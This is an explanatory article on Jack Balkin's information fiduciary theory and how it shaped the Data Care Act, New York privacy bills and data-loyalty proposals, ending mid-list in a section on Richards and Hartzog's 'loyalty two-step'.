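# Jack Balkin's information fiduciary idea in legislation and AI governance proposals

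## What is an information fiduciary, and how did the idea reach Congress?

An information fiduciary is a person or company, such as a doctor or lawyer, that owes special duties over someone's information because of their relationship. Jack Balkin, a professor of constitutional law at Yale, has argued since 2014 that Facebook, Google and many other online companies belong in the same category, and that American law should hold them to duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty toward the people whose data they collect. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii raised the idea with Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, at a Senate hearing in April 2018. Later that year he introduced the Data Care Act, a bill that would impose duties of this kind. State and federal privacy bills with similar language followed. In 2025 and 2026 there were proposals to place duties of loyalty on chatbots and on AI agents,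 which carry out tasks for a user.

### What a fiduciary owes

In the ordinary legal sense, a fiduciary holds and manages something valuable on behalf of another person, the beneficiary, as a trustee does with a family's money. In a short essay on his blog, *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, Balkin (2014) summarized a large body of law as two duties. The duty of care requires the fiduciary to manage the assets carefully and in the beneficiary's interest. The duty of loyalty forbids using them against the beneficiary. Loyalty usually also rules out conflicts of interest and self-dealing (using the beneficiary's assets for one's own gain), and it may require the fiduciary to disclose what it is doing with the assets.

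Balkin then asked what follows if the asset is information. The law already forbids lawyers, doctors and accountants from disclosing a client's secrets against the client's interest or exploiting them for their own benefit, and a client they betray can sue.

Balkin explained why the law singles out these professions in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), which the *UC Davis Law Review* published in April 2016. Clients depend on a professional's expertise and cannot easily observe or monitor the professional's work. Professionals also expect and encourage clients to confide in them. Because clients have little choice but to trust the professional, the law imposes duties on the professional.

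Online companies, he argued, are in much the same position. They encourage people to trust them while keeping their operations secret, and their users don't understand what will happen to their information and can't monitor it. Yet the law treats such a company as a stranger dealing at arm's length, which owes its users roughly what its terms of service promise. The company writes those terms and can usually change them by giving notice. If it were a fiduciary, it would have a duty not to use personal information against its users' interests, whatever the terms said. Courts could recognise that duty through case law, or a legislature or agency could define it.

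Others had similar ideas before Balkin. On his blog TeachPrivacy, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove credits the late Ian Kerr, who observed in 2001 that some relationships between service providers and users have all the elements of a fiduciary one. Solove argued for applying fiduciary concepts to data privacy in his 2004 book, *The Digital Person*.

Balkin's 2014 essay names only two duties, care and loyalty, and treats secrecy as something that loyalty requires. *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (Balkin, 2020) lists confidentiality as a third duty.

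Balkin wrote in the 2014 essay that the law need not treat Facebook or Google exactly like a pediatrician or a psychotherapist, and that their duties should fit the service they provide and the dependence they encourage. Because these businesses rely on trade secrets, the limits on self-dealing and the duty to be candid might look quite different. A small firm can be an information fiduciary, and neither large size nor a search function is enough to make a company one.

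All this is sensible, but the essay gives no rule for the hardest question, which is how far a loyal company may go in selling advertisers access to its users. Facebook makes its money this way, yet a doctor who made a living by selling advertisers access to patients would clearly be betraying their trust. Khan and Pozen (2019) later emphasized this difficulty in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*.

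### Why go through fiduciary law at all?

The First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, can make it hard for Congress to simply prohibit certain uses of data, because American courts have sometimes treated the use of data as speech. Harold Feld, a telecommunications lawyer, reviews the cases in *Information Fiduciaries Good Framework Bad Solution*. In *US West v. FCC*, a court found that companies have a First Amendment interest in using customer information for marketing. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, on Feld's reading, the Supreme Court held that a privacy law aimed at advertising, but not at other uses of the same data, must survive the strictest constitutional review.

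Balkin's way around this starts from professional secrecy. A stranger who learns an embarrassing fact about a person may well have a constitutional right to publish it, but the person's lawyer generally does not, and the First Amendment does not bar the client from suing a lawyer who publishes it. The fact is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the relationship. If an online company has the same kind of relationship with its users, the government can enforce that relationship by restricting what the company discloses and how it uses what it knows.

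Balkin pointed out that some fiduciary obligations arose long after 1791, in reply to the possible objection that professional secrecy is a historical exception that predates the First Amendment and that legislatures cannot extend. He proposed a functional test of whether people inevitably place the same kind of trust in certain online businesses as they do in professionals. He argued that the First Amendment cannot settle this in the abstract and becomes relevant only after courts and legislatures have judged which modern roles resemble older fiduciary roles.

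Balkin's argument depends on that ordering. If a legislature could reduce any company's speech rights by calling it a fiduciary, the First Amendment would protect very little. The company must therefore actually resemble a fiduciary, and a court would presumably want to check that it does. Balkin accepted that a company might keep a right to disclose information in certain circumstances, depending on how strong the duty was and whether users could waive it.

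Balkin also applies this reasoning to government searches. Under the third-party doctrine, associated with the Supreme Court case *Smith v. Maryland*, people generally lose their constitutional expectation of privacy in information they have given to someone else. Balkin would modify the doctrine because people can reasonably expect a fiduciary not to share their secrets with anyone, including the police. In his view, the government should need a warrant, or at least a sufficiently good reason, to get sensitive data from a fiduciary.

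### Third parties, algorithms and people who are not customers

If the duty bound only the company that first collected the data, that company could easily escape it by handing the data to a firm with no such duty. The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 showed how data can be passed on in this way. Aleksandr Kogan, an app developer, had gathered information through Facebook and sold it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 300,000 people had agreed to share data with the app, which used their lists of friends to reach some 87 million.

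Balkin (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces that Facebook is an Information Fiduciary*, wrote that Facebook's obligations "run with the data". The phrase echoes property law, where certain promises run with the land and bind each new owner. Facebook must make sure that any business it lets see or use its users' data takes on the same duties of trust and non-manipulation. Facebook would then be responsible for its choice of partners as well as its own conduct.

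By then Balkin had already applied the model to artificial intelligence. *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* began as a lecture he gave at Ohio State University on 27 October 2016 and was published in 2017. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's stories, in which engineers program three laws into every robot, but Balkin's laws bind people and organisations. He warned against what he called the homunculus fallacy, the belief that there is a little person inside the program with good or bad intentions. He focused instead on the business or government that uses the machine to exercise power over others.

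Balkin's first law makes the operators of robots, algorithms and AI agents information fiduciaries, with duties of good faith and fair dealing toward their "end-users, clients and customers". This is broader than his 2014 proposal, which covered online services that hold sensitive personal data. But the duties are owed only to these groups. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software, for example, is not the software company's client and probably not the employer's either.

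Balkin proposed a weaker protection for the general public, to whom businesses would owe no duty of loyalty. Businesses must not commit "algorithmic nuisance", which means using their advantages in information and computing power to shift the harms of their activities onto everyone else. He thought such harms were better compared to pollution than to intentional discrimination.

That line between customers and outsiders is awkward for a theory of data privacy. In a 2018 essay for the Hoover Institution, Balkin himself pointed out that the more companies know about their users, the more they know about anyone who resembles those users, including people who are not clients. A company could therefore draw inferences about people to whom it owes no fiduciary duty.

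### From a proposed bargain to a Senate hearing

The 2014 essay had already proposed a way to get companies to cooperate. Because it is difficult to define in advance which services should count as information fiduciaries, Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, had suggested letting companies designate themselves in return for benefits such as tax incentives or legal immunities. Balkin and Zittrain (2016) turned this suggestion into a political offer in *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy*, published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2016.

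Balkin reproduced the terms the same day in *A Grand Bargain to Protect Digital Privacy* (2016). A company that signed up would agree to handle data fairly, which meant guaranteeing security and privacy and disclosing any breach. It would also agree not to use personal data to discriminate unfairly against its users or to abuse their trust, and to sell or pass on data only to firms that had accepted similar rules. In return, the federal government would override, or "preempt", many state and local laws.

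Relief from state law was therefore the only inducement. Balkin and Zittrain called their proposal the Digital Millennium Privacy Act and modelled it on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which gives online services a safe harbour from copyright liability if they follow certain rules. Joining would be voluntary, and a company that declined would face state legislation, state attorneys general and class actions, as before. Some companies, including Microsoft, already found these burdensome enough to be open to a federal law. Balkin and Zittrain thought the public need not give up any privacy right that a state had recognised, because companies might value a single set of rules even if it was demanding. They may be right, but the terms they listed do not guarantee that the public would keep those rights.

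They offered the same safe harbour to companies that use algorithms in finance, marketing and employment decisions. This seems slightly inconsistent with the robotics lecture Balkin gave about three weeks later, in which he reserved fiduciary duties for customers and clients, since job applicants are usually neither.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal drew attention to the idea. In his March 2018 response, Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook had "a responsibility to protect your data" and conceded a breach of trust between Facebook and its users. Balkin took this as an acknowledgement that Facebook was an information fiduciary, though Zuckerberg had not used the term. The title of Balkin's post is stronger than its text, which says that Facebook had not agreed to whatever legal rules might come with the concept and that its lawyers would surely deny any admission.

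On 10 April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified before a joint hearing of the Senate's Judiciary and Commerce committees. According to the U.S. Senate's record, Senator Brian Schatz began by noting that Facebook's terms of service ran to about 3,200 words with 30 links, one of which led to a data policy of about 2,700 words with 22 more links. He said people had "no earthly idea what they are signing up for". He also asked whether WhatsApp messages influenced the advertisements people saw, and doubted that users legally owned their data, because if they did, "we would be getting a cut".

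With his time running out, Schatz said he had read an article that week by "Professor Jack Balkin at Yale", but did not name the article. He compared the trust placed in an information fiduciary to the trust placed in a doctor or lawyer, and said technology companies should hold personal data in trust. He asked whether Zuckerberg was open to putting the idea into statute. Zuckerberg called it "certainly an interesting idea" and said that Balkin was very thoughtful in this area and that the idea deserved consideration, but he made no commitment on Facebook's behalf. Earlier in the hearing, he had told another senator that he would welcome regulation "if it is the right regulation".

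The exchange is unusually good evidence of influence because Schatz, who later sponsored a bill, credited the idea to Balkin by name and on the record. Schatz adopted the term, the comparison with doctors and lawyers, and the notion of data held in trust. He did not mention the First Amendment or the idea of companies accepting duties in exchange for relief from state law.

Two days later, Balkin explained in The Verge's *This plan would regulate Facebook without going through Congress* why he preferred his approach to the consent rules then before Congress and about to take effect in Europe. "It's very easy to get consent from end users," he said, because they "just click and go". A fiduciary rule would apply whether or not users read the terms, and a federal agency or a state legislature could adopt one without Congress. The Verge expected a serious court challenge to any such rule, most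 likely over the First Amendment or conflict with federal law, and noted that it would not address Facebook's monopoly power.

The idea's early supporters did not all mean the same thing by loyalty. Balkin's basic requirement in 2014 was that a company should not use data against its users. In his *New York Times* opinion article *Mark Zuckerberg Can Still Fix This Mess*, Zittrain backed Balkin's argument but described fiduciaries as professionals who must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. That standard is much stricter, because an advertisement chosen using personal data may put the company's interests first without harming the user.

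The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, went further still when it endorsed information fiduciary rules in October 2018. It credited the proposal to "several law professors" without naming them. Under the rules EFF sketched, a company would have to act in its customers' best interests "without regard to the interests of the business", although it could still profit from their data. It is not obvious how a company would do both, but EFF's examples are more helpful. A company could not target advertisements using a phone number that a customer had supplied for account security, or secretly run experiments on customers' moods. A social network that urged people to vote could not send the reminder only to those likely to vote the way the company preferred.

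EFF wanted customers to be able to sue and smaller firms to be fully or partly exempt. It acknowledged that fiduciary rules suit companies that have a contract with the person concerned, but fit badly with credit agencies and other firms that gather data on people they never deal with. The rules may also do little to govern whether a company should collect the data in the first place. EFF therefore wanted fiduciary duties in addition to other privacy rights, such as consent before collection, and opposed any federal fiduciary law that would override state laws providing those rights. Two years earlier, Balkin and Zittrain had proposed relief from state law as the incentive for companies to accept fiduciary duties.

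## What would the Data Care Act require, and does it do what Balkin proposed?

Schatz introduced the Data Care Act, S. 3744, on 12 December 2018, with 14 other Democratic senators as co-sponsors. Section 3 would impose duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online companies, the same three as in Balkin's model, but the bill does not use the word "fiduciary". According to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want Internet Companies to Be Liable for Data Loss*, Schatz told reporters that he preferred "data care" because "information fiduciaries" had too many unrelated legal associations. He kept the comparison with doctors and lawyers.

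The Data Care Act is probably narrower because it leaves out the word "fiduciary." If a statute used that word, a court might apply the older rules on trustees, including the strict limits on self-dealing. Under the Act, a company would owe only the duties the bill spells out.

Sonkar (2019), in *The Data Care Act*, traced the bill's conceptual basis to Balkin. Pozen (2019), in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, wrote that the bill "would inscribe Balkin's scholarship in the U.S. Code". Pozen's description overstates the match, because two of the bill's three duties are much narrower than Balkin's.

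### The three duties

The bill applies to any entity that collects identifying data about its users over the internet in the course of business, even if the collection is incidental. It has no test of trust or dependence, so it would cover a pizzeria with an online order form. This breadth fits poorly with Balkin's First Amendment argument, which depends on the company resembling a doctor or a lawyer. But Balkin later extended his model to all businesses that collect users' information in return for services, in a 2020 passage that Tuch quotes in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. The version that Schatz introduced three years after the first bill, the U.S. Senate's *Data Care Act of 2021* (2021), allows the FTC to exempt categories of company, which could include the pizzeria, after considering their size, their activities and the sensitivity of their data.

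The Data Care Act protects only end users. If a company copies a phone number from a user's address book, it owes no duty to the person the number belongs to unless that person also uses the service. Balkin's 2020 essay, *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, would extend companies' duties to anyone whose data they collect in the course of business.

Under the duty of care, a company must reasonably secure identifying data against unauthorised access and promptly notify users of a breach involving their sensitive data. Sensitive data includes Social Security numbers, fingerprints, passwords, health information and private messages. Sonkar objected that the list leaves out race, gender and sexual orientation, and saw no clear reason to limit notices to sensitive data.

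The 2021 text also has a gap in its notice requirement, which applies when a company breaches its *duty* to secure the data reasonably. Read literally, the requirement would not cover a company that took reasonable precautions and still lost data to hackers. State breach-notification laws, which the bill leaves in force, would usually require notice in that case.

The Data Care Act's duty of care covers little more than data security. Balkin's is wider, since it requires a company to manage information carefully and in the user's interest. A company could breach that duty even if it kept the data secure, for instance by running it through a faulty program that wrongly marked users as bad credit risks.

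The duty of loyalty is the most important of the three, but it is narrowly worded. It covers uses of identifying data, or anything derived from it, that benefit the company "to the detriment of an end user". Such a use is unlawful only if it also causes "reasonably foreseeable and material physical or financial harm" or "would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable end user". Balkin in 2014 considered using data against the user a betrayal in itself, whereas the bill allows it when neither condition is met.

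Senator Bennet's office, in *Bennet Cosponsors New Bill to Protect People’s Personal Data Online* (2018), summarized the duty as a ban on using identifying data in ways that harm users, but the Data Care Act contains no such general ban.

Public Knowledge (2018), a group that campaigns on technology policy, welcomed the bill as a starting point but called its list of harms "woefully incomplete". The group mentions only physical and financial harm, and overlooks the bill's alternative test of unexpected and highly offensive uses. That test could apply to a company that revealed a user's pregnancy or exploited a user's depression. The criticism is still mostly right, because discrimination, manipulation and lost time count only if they are highly offensive. That standard is hard to meet for practices that are objectionable mainly because they are routine.

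Sonkar also pointed out that the bill does not define "detriment" or specify who decides whether a use is detrimental. If the company decides, it can excuse itself, and if each user decides, there could be a very large number of claims. This seems manageable because courts routinely interpret undefined words, the bill's test of offensiveness refers to a reasonable user, and the 2021 text requires the FTC to write regulations.

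The duty of confidentiality closely follows Balkin's requirement that the duties "run with the data". A company may share or sell identifying data only in ways consistent with care and loyalty, and only with a recipient that accepts the same three duties by contract. It must also take reasonable steps, including regular audits, to check that the recipient fulfills those duties.

The Cambridge Analytica case shows how unevenly these duties work. Public Knowledge pointed out that the bill would not have required Facebook to notify its users, because of its limits on breach notices. But the duty of confidentiality would have required Facebook to bind Kogan by contract before giving him the data, and then to audit him.

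### A paid detour

Sonkar explains loyalty with an example from Balkin. Google Maps should not recommend a route past an IHOP, a pancake restaurant chain, as the best one just because IHOP paid for it. Suppose a map app does this, and the detour adds three minutes to each driver's trip.

The app used identifying data, because it needs a particular phone's location to plan the route. It benefited, because the restaurant paid. The driver lost a little time and fuel, which is presumably a detriment. Under Balkin's basic standard, this is enough to make the app disloyal.

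Under the bill it has to continue. Three lost minutes are not a physical injury. The extra fuel is a foreseeable financial loss, but a few cents are unlikely to be "material". Adding up the losses of a million drivers doesn't obviously help, because the clause refers to harm to "an end user". A company that takes a tiny amount from each of many people is therefore fairly safe.

The remaining question is whether the detour is unexpected and highly offensive. Most drivers would not expect it, at least if the company kept the payment secret. They would be annoyed to find out, but "highly offensive" is a demanding standard, which American courts also use to decide whether an intrusion on someone's privacy is serious enough to sue over. A sponsored detour probably falls short. The company could weaken the case further by announcing that it accepts payment for routes, since users who know about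 the practice would hardly find it unexpected. Disclosure would then help protect the company, although Balkin wanted companies' duties to depend less on disclosure.

Different facts could change the result. If the driver was taking a sick passenger to a hospital, and the app had reason to know it, the delay might cause foreseeable physical harm. If the app had inferred from the driver's searches that they were a recovering alcoholic, and a bar had paid for the detour, most people would find that highly offensive. The loyalty clause would add little for the ordinary detour, though the FTC might still challenge the hidden payment as deceptive under its existing powers, which the bill preserves.

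### Enforcement

The FTC would treat a violation as a breach of one of its own rules on unfair or deceptive practices. The agency can seek civil penalties for knowing breaches of such rules, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice that no rule covers. The bill would also extend the FTC's authority to nonprofits and to common carriers such as telephone companies, which normally fall outside its jurisdiction.

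State attorneys general and other state consumer protection officials could sue on behalf of residents. They would normally have to notify the FTC first, and the FTC could join the case. While an FTC case was pending, an attorney general could not sue the same defendant on the same facts.

For knowing or repeated violations, the 2021 text lets a state seek a penalty based on the number of days of violation or the number of users harmed, whichever is greater. The court multiplies that number by an amount up to the maximum in section 5(m)(1)(A) of the FTC Act. eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) lists the maximum as $53,088. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, Vought (2026) told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had left officials without the price data for the usual inflation adjustment.

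Suppose a company knowingly violates the Act for 30 days and harms 10,000 users. Because the number of users is greater than the number of days, the maximum penalty is 10,000 × $53,088, or $530,880,000. If the state could prove the violation but no harm to anyone, the maximum would be 30 × $53,088, or $1,592,640, though a court could set either figure lower. The maximum therefore depends heavily on whether the state can prove harm, which is the hardest thing to prove for many privacy violations.

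The bill gives users no express right to sue, although EFF had wanted one. Users could not waive the Act's protections, however, even by agreeing to a company's terms of service.

The bill would also leave state privacy laws in place, whereas the bargain Balkin and Zittrain proposed in 2016 had offered companies relief from them. Schatz told reporters that Congress was in "a relatively strong bargaining position" because technology companies feared state privacy laws and needed federal action. He was probably right about the fear, but his bill gave companies little reason to support it, because it would have added a federal law without relieving them of the state ones.

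### Can a company be loyal to both users and shareholders?

Public Knowledge also complained that the bill did not address conflicts between a company's duties to its users and its duties to shareholders. Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, made this conflict central to their 2019 critique.

Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, sets out Khan and Pozen's argument before answering it. Most of the companies concerned are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must manage a company for the benefit of its stockholders. Khan and Pozen argue that addictive use, divisive content and weaker privacy norms are generally good for Facebook's business. If Facebook put its users first, it would make the site less addictive, play down sensational material and protect privacy better, all of which would threaten its profits. Its directors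 might then have to violate their duty to stockholders to honour the duty to users.

Khan and Pozen considered several ways to resolve the conflict between directors' duties to users and to shareholders. Directors could put users first, but Khan and Pozen thought Delaware law didn't allow this. Loyalty to users might pay off in the long run, but then companies like Facebook would presumably have tried it. A legislature could rewrite corporate law, but neither Balkin nor Zittrain had proposed that. The remaining possibility was that duties to users would give way whenever they seriously threatened the firm's value, which left the purpose of those duties unclear.

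They also argued that the companies' self-interest was too strong for a fiduciary relationship. To produce anything recognisably fiduciary, legislators would have to force fundamental changes in how these companies operate.

Their last objection was political. They feared the fiduciary model would make people complacent about the companies' power and would "cannibalize rather than complement" more ambitious reforms. In other work, Khan had examined structural separation, which would break up the platforms by line of business.

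Tuch begins his reply to the first objection by pointing out that directors owe duties to the company and its stockholders, while Balkin would place a separate duty to users on the company itself. So no one person or firm would owe fiduciary loyalty to both stockholders and users. Laster, a Delaware judge, described directors' duties the same way in a 2024 case against Zuckerberg.

This alone would not settle much, since the directors still decide what the company does. Tuch's better argument is that Delaware law requires directors to seek profit within the law, so they may not break a statute even when doing so would be profitable. If Congress required Facebook to be loyal to its users, directors who obeyed would not be cheating shareholders, any more than they do by paying taxes. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, both Delaware corporations, already owe fiduciary duties to some of their customers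 while their directors owe duties to shareholders.

Tuch adds that courts rarely punish directors for failing to maximise profit, because under the business judgment rule judges defer to decisions that directors make in good faith and on an informed basis. The famous exception is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (Michigan, 1919). Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends while he expanded the business and cut car prices. He testified that the company existed to do good for everybody and "incidentally to make money", which few directors of a technology company would admit.

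Serwin, Richards and colleagues, in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, go further than Tuch. They argue that where a business depends on personal data, its directors' existing duties require them to oversee whether the company obtained the data lawfully and can keep using it. This duty could discourage reckless uses of data that expose the company to legal risk, but users could not enforce it because directors owe it to the corporation.

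Balkin seems to have changed his position on whether his model conflicts with directors' duties to shareholders. Khan and Pozen reported that he had told them in conversation that those duties would have to be curtailed in important respects, but in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* he calls his model fully consistent with them.

On this point Tuch and Balkin, in his later work, have the better argument, at least for a statute like the Data Care Act. The conflict is more serious for the voluntary scheme of 2016, because directors could join it only if they believed that joining was good for shareholders. The conflict also remains wherever a statutory duty is vague, because a board that must obey the law but wants to maximise profit will interpret terms like "detriment" and "highly offensive" as narrowly as its lawyers say it can.

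The objection about business models is harder to dismiss. Tuch replies that self-interest is often the reason for imposing fiduciary duties, and that Khan and Pozen should be pleased if strict duties forced companies to change how they make money. Balkin also expects his model to transform existing businesses. Both replies assume a strong duty, and Tuch concedes that its supporters need to be more specific about its scope and strictness. The Data Care Act's duty is weak enough that Facebook could probably keep most of its business as it is, because most users expect targeted advertising and few find it highly offensive. Khan and Pozen's complaint about a watered-down fiduciary duty fairly describes this bill, even if it is not a good objection to every possible bill.

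Daniel Solove, writing on TeachPrivacy, thinks critics took the idea "far too literally". He had aimed to borrow concepts from fiduciary law and adapt them to privacy, and Schatz did something similar when he dropped the word "fiduciary". This is a good defence of the bill's method, but it does not strengthen the loyalty clause.

Balkin denies that his model is a substitute for antitrust law and warns that antitrust enforcement alone could make some privacy problems worse. In the 2020 essay, he proposes that online companies keep their broad legal immunity for what users post only if they become information fiduciaries, let other trustworthy applications connect to their services, and open their algorithms to government inspectors. The Data Care Act contains only a version of the first condition. Schatz described the bill as complementary to his colleagues' proposals, but that does not address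 Khan and Pozen's fear that the fiduciary model would draw political energy away from structural reform. Because the Data Care Act is not in force, there has been little chance to find out whether they were right.

### Reintroductions since 2018

LegiScan's *Data Care Act of 2018* (2018) records that the first bill died in the Senate Commerce Committee. Security Magazine's *New Senate Bill Would Protect Online Data* reports that Schatz tried again with 16 other senators, apparently in 2019. He made another attempt in 2021 with 17 co-sponsors. The latest version, S. 3570, dates from 18 December 2025. Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3570* lists 12 co-sponsors, including Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders.

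The three duties have stayed the same, but the 2021 text added section 3(c), which applies them directly to anyone who receives identifying data from an online service provider. Under the 2018 bill, a recipient that misused the data might only have broken its contract with the provider. Under the new clause, the FTC or a state could pursue the recipient itself. This brings the bill closer to Balkin's proposal, but the clause mentions only transfers by a provider, so if the recipient passed the data on, the next firm might be bound only by contract. The 2025 version keeps the clause, according to the section-by-section summary on CongressDocket, a website about bills in Congress.

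The bill has never attracted much support outside Schatz's party. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, suggested on the day of the Zuckerberg hearing that Congress might treat social media platforms as information fiduciaries, but no Republican sponsored the 2018, 2021 or 2025 versions. In September 2026 Modern Action, a site that helps people write to Congress about bills, still listed S. 3570 in the Commerce Committee, with no vote scheduled and no action since the day Schatz introduced it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

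## How did state and later federal privacy bills change the idea?

On 9 May 2019, five months after Schatz introduced the Data Care Act, Democratic state senator Kevin Thomas introduced a much bolder bill, the New York Privacy Act. It put companies under the heading "data fiduciary", the kind of label Schatz had avoided, and ranked their customers above their shareholders. Later versions dropped both features. In Congress, several sponsors adopted the word "loyalty" but disagreed about what it should forbid.

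### New York's data fiduciary

The text is easiest to follow in the Assembly's matching bill, the New York State Assembly's *New York privacy act* (2019). Section 1102 covers every legal entity that collects, sells or licenses consumers' personal information. Each must "exercise the duty of care, loyalty and confidentiality expected of a fiduciary" in securing that data against a "privacy risk". It must also act in the consumer's best interests, "without regard to the interests of the entity, controller or data broker". (A controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data.)

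EFF had used nearly the same phrase seven months earlier, and American law on brokers and investment advisers contains a similar one. Taken literally, the phrase would stop a company from giving any weight to its own revenue when it decides how to use data. However, the sentence ends with the standard of what a reasonable consumer would expect in the circumstances, and such a consumer presumably expects a free service to make money somehow.

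The bill defines "privacy risk" far more broadly than the Data Care Act defines harm. The list includes anxiety, embarrassment, significant loss of time, unwanted marketing, price discrimination and worse terms for credit or insurance. It also includes effects that limit a consumer's choices or influence their responses, if the company can foresee those effects and the consumer cannot. FedArb's *Implications of the ‘Data Fiduciary’ Provision* (2020) concluded from the length of the list that the duties were meant to apply in a wide variety of situations. Price discrimination is not a security problem, so much of the list would have no effect if the fiduciary duties covered only protecting data from hackers, as a company's lawyer would probably argue from the word "securing".

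After these broad sentences, section 1102 repeats the three duties of the Data Care Act almost word for word. The drafters left in a ban on uses that benefit "the online service provider to the detriment of an end user", although the New York bill defines neither term and uses "controller" and "consumer" elsewhere. This is good evidence that they worked from Schatz's text, but it connects the bill to Balkin only indirectly.

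The copying also left the section inconsistent. A company whose map app sends drivers on a three-minute detour because a restaurant paid for it has not acted in the drivers' best interests without regard to its own, so it seems to break the general rule. But the detour is probably lawful under the copied loyalty clause, as it is under the Data Care Act. The bill does not specify whether the copied clause is a minimum or the full definition of loyalty, so a court could read it either way.

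Section 1102 also directly addresses the conflict that Khan and Pozen emphasised, stating that the duty to consumers "shall supersede any duty owed to owners or shareholders". No version of the Data Care Act has such a clause. Section 1102's clause may have been weaker than it looks, because American courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to directors' duties, and most large technology companies were incorporated in Delaware. If Tuch is right that directors must obey a statute even when breaking it would be profitable, the clause was also largely unnecessary.

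Two other features of the section depart from Balkin's idea. It opens by banning any use of personal data without "express and documented consent", whereas Balkin turned to fiduciary law partly because consent is so easy to get. It also applies to data brokers, which the bill defines as firms that gather information mainly from sources other than the people concerned. Those people have usually never heard of the broker, so they can hardly trust it, and Balkin's First Amendment argument depends on trust.

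The New York bill's enforcement provisions were also stronger than those in Schatz's bill. The 2019 version would have given consumers a right to sue, according to JD Supra's summary. The New York State Assembly's *New York privacy act* (2021), the text it took up again that January, let anyone injured by a violation seek an injunction, actual damages or both, and let the court award attorney's fees. The attorney general could also sue. Each person whose data a company had unlawfully processed counted as a separate violation in calculating damages and penalties.

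### What happened to it

According to LegiScan's *NY S05642* (2019), Thomas's bill died in committee. The Assembly sponsors kept section 1102, on data fiduciaries, in January 2021, but on 27 May they replaced almost the whole bill and removed that section, including its best-interests rule and its clause on shareholders.

The new text introduced "duty of loyalty" as a heading but gave the phrase a much weaker meaning. If a company could foresee that a use of data would go against a consumer's physical, financial, psychological or reputational interests, it had to tell the consumer before asking for consent, and could go ahead if the consumer agreed. This is close to the opposite of what Balkin intended, since a client's signature on a form does not normally free a lawyer to work against the client. The loyalty heading also covered a ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, including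 interfaces designed to wear down a person's resistance. This ban is more useful because it limits how a company may obtain consent.

By January 2023, the phrases that New York's privacy bill borrowed from the Data Care Act had lost most of their force. The State Senate's text from that month replaced the outright ban on processing that might benefit a company to the consumer's detriment, or that would be unexpected and highly offensive, with a requirement for a written assessment of risks and benefits. Consumers could still sue over certain rights, such as the right to opt out, but not over a breach of the duty of loyalty.

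The New York State Senate passed the *New York privacy act* (2023) twice, in 2023 and 2024. The bill went to the Assembly's consumer affairs committee on 3 June 2024 and got no further.

Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the latest version, the New York State Senate's *New York Privacy Act* (2025), on 23 January 2025. It does not explicitly impose a duty of loyalty or care. It keeps the ban on abusive practices but drops the ban's old heading, and it includes rules on opting out, sensitive data and how long a company may keep information. Its only duty of confidentiality applies to people who process data on a company's behalf. Only the attorney general can enforce the bill, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

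FastDemocracy's *S 3044* (2025) shows that the bill moved to the Senate's finance committee in May 2025 and returned to the Internet and Technology Committee on 7 January 2026. BillTrack50 lists no later action. The bill lapses at the end of 2026 unless both chambers pass it first.

The fiduciary language was not clearly the reason the early versions failed, because the bill has still not become law without it. The sponsors also removed broad rights to sue during the same years, and companies tend to oppose such rights at least as strongly as fiduciary duties.

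### Other state bills, and the laws that passed

Massachusetts legislators tried something similar in 2021 with the Massachusetts Information Privacy Act, which would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality but did not pass before the session ended. Other attempts in New York include the State Senate's *IYD Act* (2025), short for "It's Your Data", which would place a duty of care on "data extractors & miners". Its sponsor had introduced versions in two earlier sessions, and neither became law. Another New York bill borrows its name and its "Duty of loyalty" title from the federal American Data Privacy and Protection Act. North Carolina legislators have applied loyalty duties to chatbots.

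None of the roughly twenty general privacy laws that states had enacted by the end of 2025 appears to impose a duty of loyalty. Some include limited forms of the other two duties, care and confidentiality. Colorado's 2021 privacy act has a "duty of care", but it only requires reasonable measures to keep data secure. Many state laws, including Virginia's, require a contractor's staff to be under a duty of confidentiality when they handle data for another company.

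California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 comes closest to a duty of loyalty. It declares that companies should put children's privacy, safety and well-being ahead of commercial interests when the two conflict, but this is a statement of policy, and the act's enforceable requirements are elsewhere. A federal judge blocked the law in 2023 on First Amendment grounds, which suggests that a legislature cannot avoid a speech challenge just by invoking users' interests.

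### From fiduciary status to data loyalty

The law professors Neil Richards, of Washington University in St. Louis, and Woodrow Hartzog, of Boston University, have done the most to turn Balkin's idea into something a legislature could enact. Balkin begins by asking whether a company resembles a doctor or a lawyer closely enough to count as a fiduciary. Richards and Hartzog instead start with a duty they call data loyalty, under which an organisation that people trust with their data or their online experiences must not process data or design technology in ways that conflict with those people's best interests.

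A legislature can therefore create the duty without declaring that Facebook is a fiduciary or applying all of the law that governs trustees. The duty is also wider in that it covers design. A social network that made its feed hard to stop using might breach it even if it kept everyone's data safe.

Richards and Hartzog explained this method, which they call the "loyalty two-step", in a June 2022 article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A statute would begin with a general ban on conflicts with users' best interests, to catch the worst betrayals and any that nobody had foreseen. It would then add specific rules for situations where companies have the most to gain from disloyalty. Similarly, lawyers owe clients a general duty of loyalty and must also follow specific rules, such as not mixing a client's money with the firm's and not having sex with a client.

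For data, they proposed specific rules in five areas:

- **Collection**: strict limits on what a company gathers and keeps.
- **Personalisation**: rules against discrimination and against some kinds of targeted advertising.
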